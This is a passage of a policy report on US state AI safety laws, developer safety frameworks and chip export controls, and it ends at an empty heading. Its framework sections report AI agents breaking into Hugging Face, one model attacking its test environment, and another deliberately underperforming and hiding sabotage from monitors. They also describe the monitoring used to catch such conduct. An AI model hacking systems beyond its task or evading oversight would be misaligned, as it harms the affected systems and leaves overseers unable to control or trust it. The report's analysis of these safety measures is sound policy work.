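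Every category except deception requires that harm has already happened. The theft of a frontier model's weights is not a reportable incident in California if nobody is hurt, whereas signatories to the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report the same theft. Deception can be reportable without harm, but the developer has to judge whether the episode demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an agent switched off its monitoring to finish a routine coding task sooner, a company could reasonably decide that it did or did not.

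### Whistleblowers and penalties

Because the state sees so little directly, it depends heavily on employees to report problems. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, the developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues.

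The protection is fairly strong for the employees it covers. If an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Employees can ask for a court order while the case continues and recover lawyers' fees if they win. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem, and inform directors and senior officers about the reports every quarter.

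*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed the group of employees eligible for its whistleblower protections. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role is probably not eligible. Such an engineer keeps their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a breach of the law. Exclusion from SB 53's protections therefore matters most when something is dangerous but legal, which could be common because SB 53 prohibits so little.

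A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, doesn't report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. A company large enough to face a €600 million fine under the AI Act would risk up to $1 million per violation under the state law. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty section doesn't mention them.

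### What California dropped

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, got a tougher bill, SB 1047, through the legislature in 2024. Lawfare describes its main requirements as mandatory outside audits, a "kill switch" to shut a model down, and developer liability for catastrophic harms. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it would restrict all applications of frontier AI alike and didn't fit the pace of technological change. SB 53 contains none of these four provisions. A company must describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't have to commission an audit, and people injured by a model must rely on ordinary liability law.

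After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers for recommendations. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener based SB 53 on it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than the vetoed one. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill was weakened further before it reached Newsom, after lobbying by the technology industry.

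### What New York changed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in 2025. That version differed considerably from California's law, SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it unless lawmakers replaced the whole text with SB 53. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a version that used much of California's text but kept several of New York's own provisions. The legislature enacted those changes in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) page.

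New York's law uses the same two tiers and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as SB 53. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first, so a company can't gain time by prolonging its internal investigation. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger stays the same.

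New York also creates an office for the law within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can write regulations and consider new reporting or publication requirements, such as on what a company learned after an incident. In California, the developer may choose a reasonable schedule for reporting on internal use, but in New York the office has to agree to the schedule. Frameworks must describe "in detail" how a company handles each risk, and the office can define what "in detail" means.

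Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner after a change of ownership or another material change, and they share the office's costs. The penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day. The requirement resembles a licence, but the Act gives the office no power to reject a statement because a model is unsafe. The filings produce a public list of large frontier developers, which California lacks. The state also learns who owns these companies, which is useful to anyone worried about concentration of power.

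Under New York's RAISE Act, a first violation of the main duties can cost $1 million, as in California, but later ones can cost $3 million each. The act has no whistleblower provisions, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities in New York.

### What Illinois added

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to the Daily Herald, he said that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation. Illinois took the 72-hour deadline, the ownership disclosure and the higher penalties from New York, and the whistleblower provisions from California. The act also protects all employees from retaliation for reporting a violation in good faith.

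Illinois requires a yearly audit, which the California and New York laws do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large frontier developer must hire an outside firm with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, though the developer can require auditors to read them on its premises and take no copies.

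The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, lists material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. This addresses a weakness of SB 53 by having someone outside the company examine the evidence. But the auditor mainly checks compliance with a framework that the company wrote, so a company with very low standards could get a clean report by meeting them.

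Some duties in the Illinois law start in 2027 and others in 2028, although the Daily Herald reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. The statute requires disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, and frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028. It gives no separate date for incident reports or whistleblower protection, so these begin when the law as a whole takes effect, which LegiScan's *IL SB0315* gives as 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) divides the dates in the same way. The duty to publish transparency reports also starts in 2027, but the risk summaries in them will probably contain little until the companies need frameworks in 2028.

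| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
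| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Ownership disclosure | No | Every two years | Yearly |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Power to add reporting duties by regulation | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

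Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers of frontier models will operate nationwide, including in these states. A company will probably prepare to meet the strictest version of each duty, using one framework for all three states and planning to report incidents within 72 hours. A federal law could still override all three.

### SB 53's first year

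The largest developers had safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, but the legislature complained that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. Since January 2026, the state has been able to sue a developer for breaking its published framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats basic questions about the law as still open ten months later, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

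Outsiders have had little information for judging how well the law works. Incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and the summaries on internal use are all exempt from public-records requests. The first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers are not due until 2027, and will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Because there are so few companies in the upper tier, officials may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

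SB 53's best-known test was the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which the state judged to be below the law's reporting threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the original bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

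California passed two bills on auditing in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as a state-recognised framework for auditing AI, with independent verification organisations like those of Connecticut and Virginia. Having recognised auditors would make it easier for California to adopt an auditing duty like Illinois's later.

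Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker want to go further than SB 53. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes their proposal as "speed limits" meant to slow the technology's advance. *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, on Becker's own site, says the bill would provide safeguards against rapidly escalating capabilities. A law that limited the pace of development would be closer to a superintelligence ban than SB 53 is, because SB 53 lets a company build whatever it likes if it follows its own framework.

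### The argument over disclosure

Critics object that SB 53 mostly holds companies to promises they wrote themselves, and that nobody regularly checks whether they keep them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the second objection. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

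Letting developers write their own commitments also gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer commits to withholding any model that helps a novice grow a dangerous virus, and another commits only to "appropriate safeguards". If both release equally dangerous models, the state has a clear case against the first developer but a weak one against the second. New York's requirement for detail reduces this problem, and publication helps a little because journalists and customers can compare frameworks, but neither gives the second developer a standard to meet.

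Defenders of disclosure reply that legislators don't yet know what a good standard would be. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors say that early rules may lock in methods that don't work, but that waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies show how they manage risk, so that legislators can base later rules on evidence. Several people who worked on the Carnegie study now have a stake in this debate. One author has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the group, has moved to OpenAI.

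Their argument is good, within limits. Before SB 53, a developer could drop a safety commitment without telling anyone, and now a large developer has to publish the change and justify it. Illinois has already based a stricter law on California's text. A legislature also probably couldn't have written sound technical limits in 2025 for the models of 2026.

SB 53 gives the people who make rules little evidence to work from. Companies choose which tests to run, and the state receives summaries. Regulators could learn the most from near misses before anybody gets hurt, but these usually fall outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The state had no right to a report on the Hugging Face intrusion, even though the accident was serious enough that OpenAI asked for a stronger law.

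The Carnegie paper partly concedes this, since it lists better reporting of serious incidents and a stronger system of outside evaluation among California's remaining tasks. New York's office could probably issue a regulation requiring reports on near misses, but California's legislature would have to amend the statute.

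## Safety frameworks written by the developers

The safety frameworks that California now requires began as voluntary documents. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, proposed them in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The most important frameworks belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models.

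### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

Under a safety framework, a company names a dangerous ability, decides what level of it would be serious, tests its models for it, and adds safeguards or stops work if a model reaches that level.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the first serious level of biological weapons risk is a model that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic protects such models with a set of measures it calls ASL-3. Programs called classifiers screen conversations and block dangerous ones, and only trusted users can get exemptions. Outsiders can earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic also guards the model's parameters against theft. A higher level covers models that could replace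 one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon with consequences on the scale of Covid-19.

Testing is the vaguest step. Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance in 2024, because a fixed test can miss a new danger or indicate danger too early. Its staff now argue from all the evidence they have. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the argument is good enough, without a pass mark that outsiders can look up.

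OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) have the same basic design but cover different dangers:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Version and date | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 2, 15 April 2025 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems with wide access; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Misuse, including manipulation; AI that pursues unintended aims or automates AI research |
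| Name for a serious level | Capability threshold | High or Critical | Critical Capability Level |

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a model could reach OpenAI's highest level for cyberattacks without crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic does have other policies on misuse.

Companies wrote documents separate from these voluntary frameworks to satisfy regulators. Anthropic handles SB 53 in its compliance frameworks. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 for California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, and OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond what the law requires. California can sue a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53. The most ambitious commitments may be the hardest to enforce, because it is much less clear that the state could sue over a promise that appears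 only in a voluntary document, unless the promise was misleading when the company made it.

### Models in internal use

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the evidence on its models' dangers and explaining whether the benefits justify them. The report must cover an unreleased model if Anthropic determines that its risks from sabotage or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Any model that does large-scale research without human direction qualifies automatically. If a qualifying model comes into use between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it qualifies. California, by contrast, receives only confidential summaries about internal use.

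The August 2026 report disclosed an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding, agent work and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to sell it. Without the report, the public might not have known the model existed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in steps that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known faults would do little harm, and that severe unknown faults are unlikely. It also includes a review of this argument, written by Anthropic's model Claude. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken several of the steps.

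OpenAI's rules for internal use depend on the level a model reaches. A model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, welcomes its attention to models that misbehave inside the company, but says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that a safeguard works. Google DeepMind extended its oversight of internal use in September 2025, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

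### Pausing, and what competitors do

Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

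Version 3.0 ended that in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to do the latter alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

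Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. In the first, it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will catch up soon. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

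Neither promise applies if one careless rival is close behind. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not commit to it. If the company goes ahead largely because other developers' models create the same danger, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve.

OpenAI made a similar exception earlier. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

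When one company uses these exceptions, it can give another company grounds to do the same. Suppose OpenAI releases a dangerous model because Anthropic has a similar one, and Anthropic continues training because OpenAI hasn't stopped. Both could be following their frameworks while the total risk rises. This problem would remain under a superintelligence ban, because companies would still compete to sell the best lawful model.

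### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI had to apply its highest level, Critical, for the first time in August 2026. Tests of Astra, a model that was then unreleased, had produced unexpectedly strong results in coding and hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level.

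A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find flaws of every severity, unknown to the makers, in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to take a general goal, invent a new way of attacking a well-protected target, and carry out the whole attack.

OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its training computers, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved in that intrusion. After the warning of 7 August, the company also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of these tasks and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold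 on 18 August.

OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring, although no law required this safeguard. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors.

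OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that only required opening a file in the browser to run commands on the computer, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

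OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The public got the general model, while a small group of testers got access for advanced security work. More defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI's case for release depended on how much its safeguards had improved. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra, since 1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59. Real attempts aren't independent, but the estimate shows why refusals alone would not have been enough. OpenAI also runs classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts.

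OpenAI also tested the model's own conduct by giving it very hard hacking tasks and leaving an opening to attack the surrounding system instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack that system in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI relied partly on reading the model's reasoning, which had become harder to do. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) discloses that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to reveal wrongdoing there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test undetected, and it sometimes hid sabotage.

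The framework led OpenAI to test for a named danger, warn the public, restrict its own work and limit the most dangerous uses. But the two-week training pause followed an accident, and OpenAI chose the final standard for its own model, Astra, and judged that Astra met it. That standard was whether OpenAI believed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

### What the companies weakened and strengthened

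Since April 2025 the three companies have revised their frameworks in both directions:

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Moves persuasion out of the framework; permits release above "medium" risk with safeguards | Weaker |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stops requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation and more oversight of internal use | Stronger |
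| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the unconditional pause; introduces Risk Reports and public safety goals | Weaker on pausing, stronger on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Raises its security standard for misuse risks | Stronger |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff; must disclose that it has made redactions | Mixed |

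Regulation partly reversed one of these cuts. OpenAI had decided to deal with persuasion through its terms of service, for example by restricting political campaigning. A year later, its *Frontier Governance Framework* included risk tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories to the EU's Code must consider.

Independent reviewers have mostly judged the frameworks by close reading. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* rates the April 2026 revision an improvement, mainly for its new capability levels and its protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. It finds the new governance section thin and says Google still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, objects that OpenAI's approach works only for dangers that are already identified and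 measurable. This is a serious limitation for loss of control, where the worst failures may be ones that nobody thought to test for.

### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic sees or expects progress at twice the normal rate and automation is a plausible main cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so the gain would be 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

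In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the definition so that the threshold is met only if overall progress speeds up. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI researchers kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain equals two threefold gains in a row, but the threshold would not be met because progress was no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not that. This is reasonable, but it also lets a company automate a great deal of research without reaching its own threshold.

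METR soon questioned how Anthropic had applied the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Five days after that review, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for its stock-market listing, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes. The company said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, but it was uncertain.

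Anthropic plans precautions for this stage, such as logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for signs of sabotage. Its promise to delay probably does not apply. The promise applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or strong evidence that all its close competitors are careful, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

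*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless paused some training around the beginning of September. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it later delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company has paused general releases of new advanced models. These measures go beyond what Anthropic's framework clearly requires, so the company could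 end them without breaking it.

### Outside assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to give outsiders more access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. It compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside a bank. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

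Redaction can limit how much of an outside assessment readers can check, as it did in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report from early November on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The terms let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence, and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know METR's main conclusions but can check only part of its reasoning. This matters more because METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

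Anthropic's framework requires a fuller review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, see nearly everything and judge whether the redactions were reasonable. They must keep confidential details secret but may criticise the company freely. Anthropic's November finding about its future models may not trigger this review, because the requirement depends on a particular model crossing the threshold.

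In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two develop tools for examining models. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Even a short delay could matter, since OpenAI released Astra to the public less than four weeks after first warning about it.

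These assessors can judge whether a model is dangerous as well as whether the company followed its own policy, while the yearly auditors in Illinois will mostly check only whether the company followed its policy. But the Illinois auditors will have a legal right to see the evidence, whereas METR and the others have only the access that the companies agreed to give them.

### Should companies write their own rules?

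The best argument for letting companies write their own rules is that they know the most and can act fastest. OpenAI warned the public about Astra the day after reaching its preliminary finding and had new monitoring running within weeks, much faster than a legislature could have acted.

Public promises can also produce work that would otherwise lose out to commercial projects. Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but it had published the target in advance.

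Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good practices spread between companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate. He also points out that a company that leads to influence its rivals makes them race harder towards superintelligence.

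The main argument against rules that developers write for themselves is that developers can change them when they become hard to keep. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Most of the changes were minor and some were improvements, but the promise it dropped, an unconditional pause, would have been the hardest to keep. Anthropic was open about this and gave its reasons, which is better than keeping a promise on paper and ignoring it. Still, a commitment that lapses under intense competition gives little protection when people would most need it.

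Companies are well placed to design tests and technical safeguards, but they have a conflict of interest in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They earn money if they decide it is, and the public bears much of the harm if they are wrong. Anthropic itself thinks that third parties should probably determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. The laws of California, New York and Illinois don't give anyone that power.

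## Controls on AI chips and computing power

The US government can block exports of advanced AI chips to China and several other countries by refusing a licence, whereas no official in California, New York or Illinois can stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. Other controls on computing power exist only in bills before Congress, in the policies of the chip designer Nvidia or in research papers.

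### Why governments can control chips

A developer needs data, algorithms and chips to train a leading model. Data and algorithms are information, which people can easily copy and send anywhere, but chips are physical goods. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why this makes chips easier to govern: outsiders can detect large clusters, sellers can refuse a buyer, officials can count the chips, and very few firms make them.

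xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s gives an idea of the scale. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3 billion, and at 700 watts each they would draw 70 megawatts before any cooling. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. US export rules also apply to chips that factories abroad make with American technology, so officials in Washington can block a delivery from Taiwan to Malaysia.

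Small numbers of AI chips are much harder to control than large ones, because a server with eight chips fits in the back of a van, while nobody can hide a 70-megawatt data centre for long.

### US export rules in force

The US Commerce Department has been tightening its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, though not steadily, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies need a licence to send these chips to China or to other countries under a US arms embargo.

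In January 2026 the department relaxed its policy on China. Until then, its default was to refuse such licences. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers applications case by case for chips up to about the level of the H200, which is less powerful than Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their orders, and an independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to US customers.

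That cap is generous. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send 200,000 to China. Those chips, running together at half their peak speed, would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days, enough to train a frontier model as California defines it. In practice, Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

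A Chinese company could also avoid the controls by renting chips in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that already served such customers must get one by 17 February 2027 or risk losing access to future exports. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

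The rule calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order replaced the older term. This wording could confuse people following the debate about a superintelligence ban. The rule covers chips that train and run ordinary models, and it neither defines nor prohibits AI that greatly outperforms all humans. A federal law against superintelligence would therefore need its own definition.

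Morrison Foerster puts the limit for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 or H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit equals about 760 of these chips. At half their peak speed, they would need ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than eight years to reach 10^26. The rule counts connected data centres together, so a provider can't escape the limit by dividing a customer's work between them.

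The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Another part of the rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made in foreign factories.

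However, the department formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. This removed an export category for the trained parameters of certain AI models, the part of US export law aimed most directly at finished models.

The Commerce Department justifies the November rule by citing weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. These overlap with the hazards that would remain under a superintelligence ban, but the rule restricts customers according to who owns them. A Canadian company could rent ten times as much computing power in Canada without a licence, whatever it planned to do with it. American developers can buy as many chips at home as they can afford, so export controls don't make them more careful with their own agents.

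Smuggling weakens the controls further. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules.

### Customer checks and reports of training runs

Cloud companies are well placed to notice misuse because they know who pays for the chips and roughly how heavily the chips are used. Export rules already require some of them to check their customers. A Chinese buyer of H200s must screen its remote customers, and the exporter must give the US government a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Under the November rule, data centres must investigate whether anybody in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

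These checks mainly concern nationality. A provider could fully comply with the November rule and still rent 64 chips to a criminal group in Spain that wanted to adapt a published model for hacking hospitals. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a somewhat broader rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished that rule when President Biden left office a year later.

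The United States briefly required reports of large training runs too. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers notify the government of runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU still requires notice of runs above its own threshold, but California doesn't require developers to report how much computation they used.

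A reporting duty of this kind would be valuable under a superintelligence ban, because regulators can't judge whether a training run is too dangerous if they don't know about it. It would do less to address the risks of weaker models, because a report that somebody used 10^26 operations to train a model doesn't show whether the model can help someone make a virus or will obey its operators.

### The chip measures in the defence bill

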